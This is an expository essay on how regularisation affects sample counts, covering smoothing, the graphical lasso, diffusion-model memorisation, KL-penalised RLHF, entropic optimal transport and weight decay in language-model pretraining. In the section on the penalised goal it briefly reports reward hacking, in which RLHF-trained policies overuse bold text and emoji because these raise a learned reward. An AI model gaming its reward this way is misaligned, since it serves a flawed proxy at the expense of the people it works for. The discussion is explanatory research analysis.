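Smoothing can also greatly increase the number of samples needed. Suppose there are 10,000 possible symbols, but only 10 ever occur. Add-one smoothing pulls the estimate toward the uniform distribution, which is a bad guess here. After n samples, it gives the 9,990 symbols that never occur a total probability of 9,990/(n + 10,000), so its total variation error stays above 0.1 until n reaches at least 89,900. Raw frequencies reach an error of 0.1 with at most 225 samples. Mourtada analyses rules that choose the amount of smoothing from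 the data, with error bounds that depend on how many symbols effectively occur.

When the number of symbols, k, far exceeds the number of samples, n, and nothing else is known, no rule does well. *Doubly-Competitive Distribution Estimation* cites a result that the lowest achievable worst-case KL divergence is then about log(k/n), which adding a constant to every count achieves. With a million symbols and 10,000 samples, that is 4.6, compared with a worst case of 13.8 for guessing that all symbols are equally likely. The paper warns that the worst-case success of these rules doesn't carry over to practice. Language models estimate the probabilities of word sequences that mostly never appeared in their training text, so they have to rely on similarities between sequences.

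Han and colleagues found one setting in which a different penalty helps even in total variation. They limit the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is small when most of the probability falls on a few symbols, rather than the number of symbols. Their estimator sets every frequency below a threshold to zero, which is equivalent to least squares with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries. With n samples, this estimator nearly matches the worst-case error of raw frequencies with n² samples.

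That saving is much less useful in practice than the limiting formulas suggest. For H = 1 and an error of 0.1, they give about 22,000 samples for raw frequencies and 148 for the rule. But at 148 samples the proposed threshold is above 1, so the rule would set every probability to zero. Its estimates also don't add up to 1, and Han and colleagues prove that raw frequencies are again optimal, in the limit, among rules that return probability distributions.

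### A network with more variables than samples

An L1 penalty can exploit structure in a distribution, as it did with sparse coefficients in regression. Suppose the data are d normally distributed variables with mean zero, such as the activity levels of d genes. Let Θ be the inverse of their covariance matrix. An entry Θᵢⱼ is zero exactly when variables i and j are independent given all the others, so the non-zero entries describe a network of direct links.

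If S is the covariance matrix of the sample, the training loss is, up to constants,

tr(SΘ) − log det Θ,

where tr is the trace. With fewer samples than variables, this loss has no minimum. Some direction v is perpendicular to every sample, so adding t·vvᵀ to Θ leaves the first term unchanged while log det Θ grows without limit. The fitted density concentrates ever more tightly on the subspace that contains the data, just as raw frequencies put all the probability on the symbols in the sample.

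In *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008) add a penalty of λ times the sum of |Θᵢⱼ| over all pairs of different variables. The minimiser then exists and is unique for every λ > 0, provided each variable varies within the sample. Moving along v now adds a penalty proportional to t, while log det Θ grows only as log t.

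Adding a small multiple of the identity to S would also produce a minimiser, so existence alone is a weak argument for the L1 penalty. The penalty also exploits sparsity. If each row of Θ has at most s non-zero entries, Ravikumar and colleagues prove that order s² log d samples are enough to estimate every entry to within order √(log d / n). With 1,000 variables and s = 5, s² log d is about 173.

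The constants in the proof are so large that it would require more than three billion samples in this example, even if every other quantity in the formula took its most favourable value. The result therefore describes how the requirement grows, and 173 is only an indication. A parameter count gives a rough idea of how many samples sparsity could save. When samples are plentiful, the expected KL divergence of maximum likelihood is about the number of free parameters divided by 2n. A full matrix for 1,000 variables has 500,500 parameters, so a divergence of 0.1 takes about 2.5 million samples. If each variable had four links and we knew which ones, there would be 3,000 parameters, and about 15,000 samples would be enough.

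The theorem also requires that the missing links not be too strongly related to the real ones. Ravikumar and colleagues describe a network of four variables with every link except one. When the correlation between certain linked variables exceeds about 0.23, the penalised method fails to recover the network, however many samples it has. In *From Graphical Lasso to Atomic Norms*, Graczyk, Kołodziejek and colleagues (2025) found a gap in one step of the original proof, where the condition on the sample covariance needs an additional factor. They give a corrected version and a new theorem with weaker conditions. In their simulations, the new theorem's threshold for recovering the network was often close to the observed one.

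### Why diffusion models don't just copy their training data

Diffusion models generate images and other data. They also estimate a distribution, but not one over a short list of symbols. Training adds random noise of variance σ² to each training image, for many values of σ², and fits a neural network to remove the noise by minimising squared loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

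Under squared loss, the best output for a noisy image x is the average of the clean images it could have come from. If the only candidates are the n training images, this is their weighted average, where image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

Suppose the squared distances from x to two training images are 1 and 2. When σ = 1, the nearer image gets 62% of the weight. When σ = 0.1, the farther image gets only about 10⁻²² of it. The last steps of generation, where σ is small, therefore pull the sample onto a single training image. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that exactly minimises the training loss returns its training samples.

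The exact minimiser thus reproduces the raw frequencies of the training set. These had a low total variation error when there were few symbols, because each symbol recurred many times. But a continuous distribution never produces the same image twice, so the raw frequencies have a total variation error of 1, the maximum, for every n. A diffusion model can therefore generalise only if something keeps it from reaching the minimum of its training loss.

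### Training time as the regulariser

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that limited training time can be enough to prevent memorisation. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

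Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Memorised images appeared only after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training photographs. With 128 photographs, copying therefore begins at about 38,400 steps, before image quality levels off. With more than about 333 photographs, there is a period in which the model generates good images that aren't copies. With 32,768 photographs, this period lasts until nearly 10 million steps.

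Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to memorisation grew in proportion to the training set size n even when they used every training example at every step. Larger training sets therefore don't delay memorisation simply because the network trains on each photograph less often. They also varied the network from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Larger networks learned and memorised sooner, but both times shrank by the same factor, so the number of photographs needed to create a gap between them hardly changed.

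They explain the delay with a simpler model whose hidden layer stays random while training adjusts only the output layer. This makes the training dynamics linear, as in early-stopped least squares. Features of the whole distribution correspond to directions with large eigenvalues, which the model learns quickly. Details of individual examples correspond to directions with much smaller eigenvalues, which take time proportional to n to learn when the network is large enough. If n exceeds roughly the number of parameters, the model can't memorise the sample however long it trains.

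More data still improves the result in this model. Before memorisation begins, the squared error of the learned denoiser falls roughly as √(d/n) in simulations, where d is the dimension of the data and n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments show that an explicit penalty isn't necessary to avoid copying. They did not compare this with training under a penalty, so it remains open whether one would reduce the number of images needed for a given accuracy.

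### An explicit penalty on the denoiser

Baptista and colleagues did test an explicit penalty. A diffusion model's output determines the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. If m(x) is the weighted average of the training images, the unpenalised minimiser has the score (m(x) − x)/σ², which becomes infinite as the noise vanishes. They penalise the squared length of the score with weight c/σ², which changes the minimiser to

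(m(x) − x)/(σ² + c).

This is the same kind of shrinkage as in ridge regression. The score now stays finite, so generation stops before the sample reaches a training point, at a distance roughly proportional to √c.

They tried this on 20 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, using the exact formula instead of a network. With c = 0.00001, all 1,000 generated points lay within 0.01 of a training point. With c = 0.01 or more, most did not. The penalty also reduced copying when they trained a small network, but so did stopping an unpenalised network's training early or giving it fewer hidden units. In a test with two simple 64 × 64 images, an unpenalised network produced new images after 20,000 passes through the data, but only copies after 50,000.

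These tests measure how often a model copies its training data, which is a poor proxy for how well it has learned the distribution. A model that slightly blurs its training images makes no exact copies, but it hasn't learned what other images look like. Baptista and colleagues don't measure how many examples each method needs to come within a given distance of the true distribution, so their results don't show that the penalty reduces that number.

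As in the single-mean example, a fixed penalty prevents the model from ever learning the distribution exactly. In the two-dimensional example, even with unlimited data and the correct starting noise, the variance of the generated points would be about 26% too large with c = 0.1 and about 5% too large with c = 0.01.

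## Does the saving survive when the penalty changes the goal?

Some theorems bound the number of samples needed to do well on the penalised objective rather than on the original loss. Doing well on the penalised objective often takes less data, so part of the saving can come from the change of goal.

In the single-mean example, suppose the goal is to minimise (m − μ)² + λm² instead of (m − μ)². The best m is now μ/(1 + λ), and the shrunken average misses the new minimum by 1/(n(1 + λ)) on average. With λ = 1, getting within 0.05 takes 10 samples instead of 20. But with μ² = 0.25, the same penalty keeps the original squared error, (m − μ)², above 0.05 at every sample size. With the same μ² and λ = 4, a guess of zero is already within 0.05 of the new minimum, so the learner needs no data.

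### A language model that stays near its starting point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people rate highly. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, model it as a contextual bandit. A prompt x arrives, the learner picks one response a, and it sees a noisy reward for that response only. A policy π gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The objective is

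E[R(x, a)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π₀),

where R is the true average reward and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηR(x, a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the best policy chooses it 52% of the time with η = 1, 73% with η = 10 and almost always with η = 100.

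Because the learner's choice probabilities change gradually with the reward, small errors in the estimated reward reduce the penalised objective only slightly. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by 0.05 and the learner estimates the difference as −0.05. Without a penalty, it always picks the worse response and loses 0.05. With the penalty and η = 1, it picks the better response 48.75% of the time instead of 51.25%, which lowers the penalised objective by only 0.00125. If the true and estimated differences are both a tenth as large, the unpenalised loss falls tenfold and the penalised loss falls a hundredfold.

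Estimation errors shrink as 1/√n, so the loss falls as 1/√n without a penalty and as η/n with a penalty. Getting within ε of the best value therefore takes about 1/ε² samples for the ordinary goal and about η/ε for the penalised goal.

Zhao and colleagues proved that about

(η²D² + η/ε) log N

samples are enough for the penalised goal, where N is roughly the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient D² measures how well data from the reference policy can tell these functions apart. For any two of them, the squared difference at any single prompt and response must be at most D² times the average squared difference under the reference policy. A reference that almost never gives certain kinds of response can make D² enormous.

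The algorithm first collects about η²D² log N ratings of the reference policy's responses, enough to estimate every reward to within 1/η. The policy computed from these estimates gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under the final policy. The algorithm then collects the remaining ratings on this intermediate policy's responses and refits the rewards to all the data. When people compare two responses instead of scoring one, the bound is multiplied by e^B, where B is the largest possible reward.

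Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) log N for η above 4 and ε below 1/256. It matches the upper bound when ε is small enough. With η = 5 and ε = 0.001, η/ε is 5,000 and 1/ε² is a million, so the minimum is 5,000.

### Later results

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage condition is unnecessary. Its algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses the learner is unsure about, so that the learner tries them. Regret is the total shortfall in the penalised objective over T rounds of learning. The paper's bound on regret grows as η log T, multiplied by measures of how complex the reward functions are, whereas the usual bound grows as √T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. The paper also extends the result to problems with several steps.

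*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that the learner doesn't need the bonus. The penalty keeps every candidate policy within a bounded ratio of the reference, so the learner still tries a range of responses. This effect weakens quickly as η grows. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a regret bound for greedy sampling that contains a factor of ηe^(2η), which is about 7 at η = 1 and nearly 5 billion at η = 10.

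Three other papers from 2026 determine when the faster rate applies. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a choice among K actions with no prompts. The regret is about ηK, up to powers of log T, as long as η is below √(T/K). When η is larger, meaning the penalty is weaker, the regret is about √(KT), as it is without a penalty. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the same two regimes for learning from a fixed data set. If the coverage and the numbers of prompts and responses are held constant, the loss is about η/n when η is below √n and about 1/√n when it is above. Both papers prove lower bounds that match up to logarithms.

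Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extends this to decisions made over a sequence of steps, when the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. With K pairs of state and action and about H steps that matter, the number of samples is of order

KH³/(ε · max(ε, 1/η)),

up to logarithms and a smaller term. A matching lower bound holds when ε is not too large. The penalty changes the growth from 1/ε² to η/ε once ε is below 1/η, and the factor of H³ is the same in both cases. Liu's simulations with H = 40 show the error falling first as 1/√n and then as 1/n, with the change near the predicted sample size.

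Liu also proves that a strong enough penalty removes the need for data, as it did for the single mean. For a single step with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy is always within η/8 of the best penalised value. With η = 0.8, it is within 0.1 without any rated responses.

### Converting back to the original goal

Suppose the designer wants the highest reward and uses the penalty only to save samples. The number of samples needed for this goal follows from the bounds above. Let L be the average of log(1/π₀(a*|x)), where a* is the best response to prompt x. A policy that always gives the best response pays a penalty of L/η. The penalised optimum is at least as good as that policy on the penalised objective. A learner within ε/2 of the penalised optimum therefore earns a reward within

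L/η + ε/2

of the best possible. To bring this down to ε, the designer can set η = 2L/ε. The η/ε term, with ε/2 as the target, then becomes 4L/ε², and the η²D² term becomes 4L²D²/ε². Both grow as 1/ε².

For example, if the reference gives each of ten responses the same probability, L is log 10, or about 2.3. The table shows the η/ε term alone, without constants or log N.

| Target ε | Penalised goal with η = 5 | η for the original goal | Original goal |
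|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 46 | 921 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 461 | 92,103 |

Ten times the accuracy costs ten times as many samples for the penalised goal and a hundred times as many for the original one.

If η stays at 5, the penalised optimum can fall well short of the best policy. When the best of the ten responses has a reward 0.42 higher than the other nine, the penalised optimum chooses it only 48% of the time and earns 0.22 less than the best policy. For any η, the shortfall in this example can be as large as 1.1/η, so guaranteeing a shortfall below ε requires η to grow in proportion to 1/ε. The faster rate begins only when ε falls below about 1/η, which is also about the size of the largest shortfall. The faster rate therefore helps the learner estimate the penalised optimum more precisely than that optimum approximates the best policy.

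Liu draws the same conclusion for multi-step problems, where the original goal again takes about KH³/ε² samples. Ji, Zhao and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best ordinary regret, and that the lower bound of order 1/ε² still applies to methods judged on ordinary reward, even if they train with a KL penalty.

A penalty can still be useful in a method for the original goal. In *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022) analyse a simple algorithm with KL and entropy penalties in its updates. The algorithm nearly attains the minimax rate for small ε, without the variance-reduction techniques that earlier algorithms of its kind needed.

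The 1/ε² count applies to the worst case, in which the rewards are almost tied. If the best response's reward always beats the others by a fixed margin Δ, η only has to grow as log(1/ε)/Δ, and the penalised method needs little more than 1/ε samples. But a learner with no penalty needs even fewer. If it rates every response equally often and picks the one with the highest average, it needs only about log(1/ε)/Δ² ratings of each, because its chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of ratings.

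### Entropic optimal transport

The same trade-off appears when estimating the distance between two distributions, P and Q. Optimal transport measures this distance as the lowest total cost of rearranging P into Q. A plan specifies how much probability to move from each point x to each point y, at a cost of c(x, y) per unit.

This cost is hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. Suppose P and Q are the same distribution on a ten-dimensional cube, so the true cost is zero. In two separate samples of n points, a point's nearest partner is typically about n^(−1/10) away, ignoring constants. This distance is about 0.5 for 1,000 points and 0.25 for a million. In d dimensions the error is generally of order n^(−1/d), so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10 billion samples when d = 10.

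Entropic optimal transport adds a penalty of τ times the KL divergence between the plan and one that pairs points from P and Q independently. (A larger τ strengthens the penalty, whereas a larger η weakens it.) The penalty spreads the probability from each point over many destinations, so the estimated cost depends less on individual neighbours. When τ is very large, the plan pairs points almost independently, and its transport cost is close to the average of c(x, y) over all pairs, which is easy to estimate. *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport* (Mena and Niles-Weed, 2019) shows that for distributions on bounded regions, the error of the penalised cost falls as 1/√n in any dimension.

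The constant in front of 1/√n depends heavily on τ. As González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport*, recount, Genevay and colleagues' 2019 bound had a constant exponential in 1/τ, and Mena and Niles-Weed reduced it to a polynomial for smooth costs. For costs that don't change too abruptly, González-Sanz and colleagues bound the gap between the average estimate and the true penalised cost by about

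τ^(−d/2)/√n.

Here d depends only on the simpler of the two distributions, as Groppe and Hundrieser (2023) also established in *Lower Complexity Adaptation for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport*. If d = 10 and we ignore constants, this bound falls to 0.1 with 100 samples when τ = 1, about 102,000 when τ = 0.5 and a trillion when τ = 0.1. These are upper bounds, so the last figure doesn't prove that a weak penalty makes estimation harder than no penalty.

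The penalty does not improve the guarantee for estimating the unpenalised cost. It changes the cost by up to about τ log(1/τ), so τ has to shrink as n grows. Balancing this change against the sampling error of about τ^(−d/2)/√n gives τ of about n^(−1/(d+2)) and an error of the same order, up to logarithms. For d = 10, an error of 0.1 then takes about 10¹² samples, compared with 10¹⁰ for the estimate without a penalty.

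A different penalty does better when the cost is the squared distance. González-Sanz and colleagues show that penalising the squared density of the plan estimates the unpenalised cost with an error of order n^(−2/(d+4)). The minimax rate is n^(−2/d) for d above 4. With d = 10 and an error of 0.1, the penalised rate corresponds to about 10 million samples and the minimax rate to about 100,000, so the penalised estimator still needs more samples than the best possible one.

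If one of the distributions is concentrated on a fixed, finite set of points, the penalised error falls as 1/√n with a constant that doesn't grow as τ shrinks. The conversion then requires no extra samples, but the unpenalised estimate also avoids the poor rate in high dimensions, so the penalty isn't needed for that.

### When the penalised goal is the real one

The designer may want the penalised optimum itself. Training a language model on reward alone can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call the alignment tax. Zhao and colleagues cite a case in which preference training without regularisation lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks. If staying near the reference policy preserves something the reward doesn't measure, the penalty is part of the goal. Then η should reflect how much that matters, and the η/ε sample count is the relevant one.

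The penalised optimum is also the posterior distribution we get by taking the reference policy as the prior and e^(ηR) as the likelihood. Liu explains that a policy's shortfall is 1/η times its KL divergence from this posterior. Reaching the penalised goal therefore means learning a distribution, and for a fixed η the divergence falls as 1/n, as it did with smoothed counts.

Even so, η/ε and 1/ε² apply to different goals, so comparing them doesn't tell us which way of training needs fewer samples to reach the same goal. Someone who wants the penalised optimum wouldn't train on reward alone, because more data would bring the policy closer to a different optimum.

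Another common reason for the penalty is that the learned reward may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues mention policies that produce too much bold text or too many emoji because these raise the learned reward. The penalty limits the damage from such estimation error, as in ridge regression, but the designer still wants a high true reward. Success should therefore be measured without the penalty, and the worst-case number of samples is again of order 1/ε².

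Zhao and colleagues also argue that the theory fits practice, since large language models improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples under KL-penalised training. But these models have already been extensively pretrained, which could account for much of that efficiency.

For transport, the case for the penalised goal is mostly practical. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the penalised cost quickly, and in high dimensions that cost may be the only one that can be estimated well from the data. But it is a less natural measure of distance, because for any τ above zero the plan moves some probability between distant points. Moving a distribution onto itself therefore has a positive cost unless the distribution is a single point.

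## How much data does stronger regularisation save in practice?

When a small language model trains repeatedly on the same limited text, strong weight decay can help about as much as doubling the amount of text. The same setting makes the model's predictions slightly worse when text is plentiful and the model sees each passage only once. The evidence for both findings is recent, and earlier experiments on images had suggested that explicit regularisation mattered little.

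### Image networks without explicit regularisers

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They switched two regularisers, weight decay and random cropping, on and off. Random cropping shows the network slightly shifted versions of each photograph. The table gives the test accuracy of two of the networks, in per cent.

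| Network | Neither | Weight decay only | Cropping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 |

Weight decay raised Inception's accuracy by 0.28 percentage points without cropping and lowered it by 0.26 with cropping. The test set has 10,000 photographs, so differences this small could easily be chance. Weight decay raised AlexNet's accuracy by between 1 and 2 points. Cropping helped both networks more than weight decay did, but it works by adding the knowledge that shifting an object in an image doesn't change what the object is.

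Inception trained with weight decay could also fit completely random labels, so the penalty was not restricting it to simple functions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

Every run in the table used the same training set, so we can't tell from these figures how many photographs weight decay saves. A gain of one point could be equivalent to adding a few hundred photographs or many thousands, depending on how fast accuracy rises with more data.

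### Half the examples on small algebraic tasks

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training examples. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to fill in the missing entries of a table such as a multiplication table. Each symbol was an arbitrary label, so the network had to infer the operation from the training entries. One table listed the product of every ordered pair of the 120 permutations of five objects, for 14,400 entries.

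On this table, training with weight decay needed less than half as many entries as most of the other methods tested, which included adding noise to the gradients, changing the learning rate and randomly switching off parts of the network. Each method was limited to 100,000 steps.

The limit on steps makes this result harder to interpret, because any method that speeds up learning will appear to need fewer examples. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to near-perfect accuracy by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would take five to eight times as many steps. In a separate run without weight decay, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table, but it took nearly a million steps. Some of the saving in examples may therefore be a saving in training time.

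*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a theory of why the number of examples matters here. It distinguishes a part of the network that memorises examples from a part that computes the rule. Weight decay favours whichever part produces confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising takes larger weights as examples accumulate, while computing the rule takes the same weights however many there are, so weight decay favours the rule above some critical number of examples. The theory predicts that this number doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some, though the strength may still affect how long training takes. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' margin theorem, an extremely small penalty is enough to select the solution.

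### A dispute about how weight decay works

Weight decay may help by changing how training proceeds rather than by penalising large weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, writing that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". In their conclusion, they more mildly called it "seldom valuable" in that role.

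Their main evidence on images comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates. After they lowered the learning rate to the same final value, the networks had the same training loss and the same weight norm, and so the same value of the penalised objective. But the networks that had started with large learning rates had lower test error, so the penalised objective alone can't explain the benefit.

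They propose that weight decay helps by preserving noise in the gradients. Without it, a classifier's weights keep growing after it has fitted the data, which drives the training loss towards zero. The random differences between gradients on different examples then vanish. Weight decay stops this growth, so the noise persists and pushes training towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. This is a conjecture, but their experiments support it. On a larger image data set, test error depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and it was lowest when the product was about 0.005.

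Their language-model experiments used a network with 124 million parameters that saw each piece of text about once. Weight decay lowered the training loss, which we would expect an ordinary penalty to raise. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was no overfitting to prevent. They reproduced the whole training curve without weight decay by changing the learning rate over time to match its effect. This worked only with 32-bit arithmetic. With the 16-bit format that most developers use, training without weight decay became unstable.

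### Why repeated passes change the result

Every example is new in a single pass, which is also why one-pass SGD succeeded on convex problems without a penalty. When training repeats the text, the model can lower its loss by memorising it.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of this memorising. They trained hundreds of language models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their formula for the validation loss is

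E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, and the next two are the costs of a small model and of short training. The last term is the cost of overfitting. It is zero for a single pass, and it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text.

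Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, so a model could be trained for about 3.3 times as many extra passes with the same overfitting penalty. But strong weight decay raised the loss of single-pass training at every compute budget. It therefore helps only when there is enough compute to repeat the text many times or to train a large model on it.

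The formula gives a break-even point of about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for 250 million tokens. Lovelace and colleagues checked this by training models with the size and number of passes that the formula gave for each setting. With about three times that much compute, strong weight decay lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 23.13 to 20.34, a reduction of 0.13 in the loss.

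A 70% cut in P has the same effect on the overfitting term as 3.3 times as much text. It is not a 70% saving in data overall, because more text would also lower the B term, whereas strong weight decay raises the single-pass part of the loss.

### A twofold saving at 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured the saving in data directly. They limited training to 200 million tokens of web text, allowed unlimited computation and looked for the lowest validation loss. Their standard recipe, which used a weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each model size, reached a loss of 3.75. Making the model larger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

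They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best value rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and 1.4 billion. A decay of 3.2 is about 30 times the usual value. With a learning rate of 0.001, it would halve a weight in about 220 steps if the training data had no effect on it, compared with about 6,900 steps for a decay of 0.1. With this tuning, larger models were consistently better, much as a well-tuned ridge penalty removes the peak in the error of least squares.

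To express the improvement as a saving, they asked how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. If a new recipe uses D tokens and the standard recipe would need D′, the data efficiency is D′/D. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train the standard recipe on four amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and fit a curve of the form A/D^α + E to its best losses.
2. Train the new recipe at several model sizes and fit a similar curve to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. For 200 million tokens, the fit is 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters, so the estimate is 3.43. This value is called the asymptote.
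3. Find the amount of text at which the standard curve reaches that loss.

The fitted data curves have exponents α between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. With α = 0.235 and E = 1.9, the data efficiency is approximately

((3.75 − 1.9)/(3.43 − 1.9))^(1/0.235) ≈ 2.2,

close to the 2.29 that Kim and colleagues report. The loss fell by only 9%, but the standard recipe needs more than twice the text to match it because its loss falls so slowly with more data. For the same reason, small errors in the loss matter. The estimated asymptotes varied by up to 0.02 between repetitions of the experiment, which is enough to move this result between about 2.1 and 2.4.

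The full recipe also uses ensembling, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their outputs. Unlike weight decay, ensembling isn't a penalty, so the contributions of the two have to be separated.

| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Data efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 | trained model |
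| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 2.29 | fitted curve |
| Ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 | trained models |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 | fitted curves |

The overall figure of 5.17 is thus the product of 2.29 for a single regularised model and about 2.3 for ensembling. Some of the 2.29 comes from model size. A regularised model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, which by the formula above is equivalent to having about 1.5 times the data. Increasing the model size without limit gives another factor of 1.5. But larger models improved consistently only with strong weight decay, so it is reasonable to credit stronger regularisation with a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3. The effects of regularisation and ensembling aren't fully separate either, because the members of the large ensembles also had strong weight decay,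 about half the best value for a single model.

A data efficiency of 5.17 at 200 million tokens means that the standard recipe would need about 1.03 billion tokens to do as well. That amount is within the range Kim and colleagues tested, so the estimate extrapolates only in the size and number of models. Without this extrapolation, the trained models give data efficiencies of 2.09 and 3.75.

It is less certain whether the saving persists with more text. If two recipes have the same floor and exponent, one needs a constant multiple of the other's data to match it at every scale. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves are close to this pattern. In the single-mean example, however, the penalty saved a fixed number of samples, so the relative saving vanished as data grew. A constant multiple is possible for Kim and colleagues because they let the model grow as large as is useful for each amount of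 text. Ridge regression also keeps its relative advantage if the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples.

### Further gains from better regularisation

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that strong weight decay helps when training on 100 million tokens. Tuning the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data together lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42.

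They then added a second term to the objective, which measures how well the model predicts each next token when some of the earlier tokens are hidden at random. This penalises a model that relies on the exact wording of a passage it has memorised. The average loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317 with 1.4 billion parameters, but by only about 0.006 with 72 million. It fell in all five repetitions at each of five model sizes. It also fell on computer code, for which they had not tuned the settings.

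Xu and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that, at 200 to 400 million tokens, adding the extra term helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The baseline already had strong weight decay, so this saving is in addition to any from weight decay. The extra term requires more computation because the model has to process both the complete and the partly hidden text.

Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, did better on scarce text than ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues found the same with a weight decay of 0.1, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the two were about equal, at 3.48 and 3.42, so most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from under-regularising the ordinary model.

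The same problem affects studies that use one weight decay for every model. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best value in 110 combinations of text, model size and number of passes. They found that the best weight decay is roughly proportional to

N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87,

where R now counts all passes, including the first. Doubling the text reduces the best value by about 45%, while doubling the number of passes raises it by about 58%. Ridge regression behaves similarly, since its best penalty grows with the number of coefficients and shrinks as examples accumulate.

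Baron and colleagues argue that the models in Lovelace and colleagues' study were badly under-regularised when trained for many passes over the data. The 70% reduction in overfitting therefore comes from comparing two fixed settings and isn't the most that weight decay can achieve. With 100 million tokens, a recipe with fixed weight decay and no ensembling reached its lowest loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations. Choosing the settings by the new rule and adding ensembling lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same computation and to below 3.20 with ten times as much.

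With the weight decay rule but no ensembling, the loss still began to rise at the largest budgets, though later than with fixed weight decay. Baron and colleagues suggest that the rule may have been extrapolated too far beyond the models used to fit it. Ensembling kept lowering the loss throughout.

### Tenfold savings on the Slowrun benchmark

Larger multiples come from a public competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, which gives entrants 100 million tokens and unlimited computation and ranks them by validation loss. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a data efficiency of about 10 for an ensemble of eight heavily regularised models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained for 32 passes through the text.

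Their own method reaches 12.9 with 960 total passes. It saves many versions of a model during training, trains each new version partly to imitate the one before, and combines their predictions with weights fitted on held-out text. The ensemble it improves on was already heavily regularised, so most of the rise from 10 to 12.9 comes from these other techniques.

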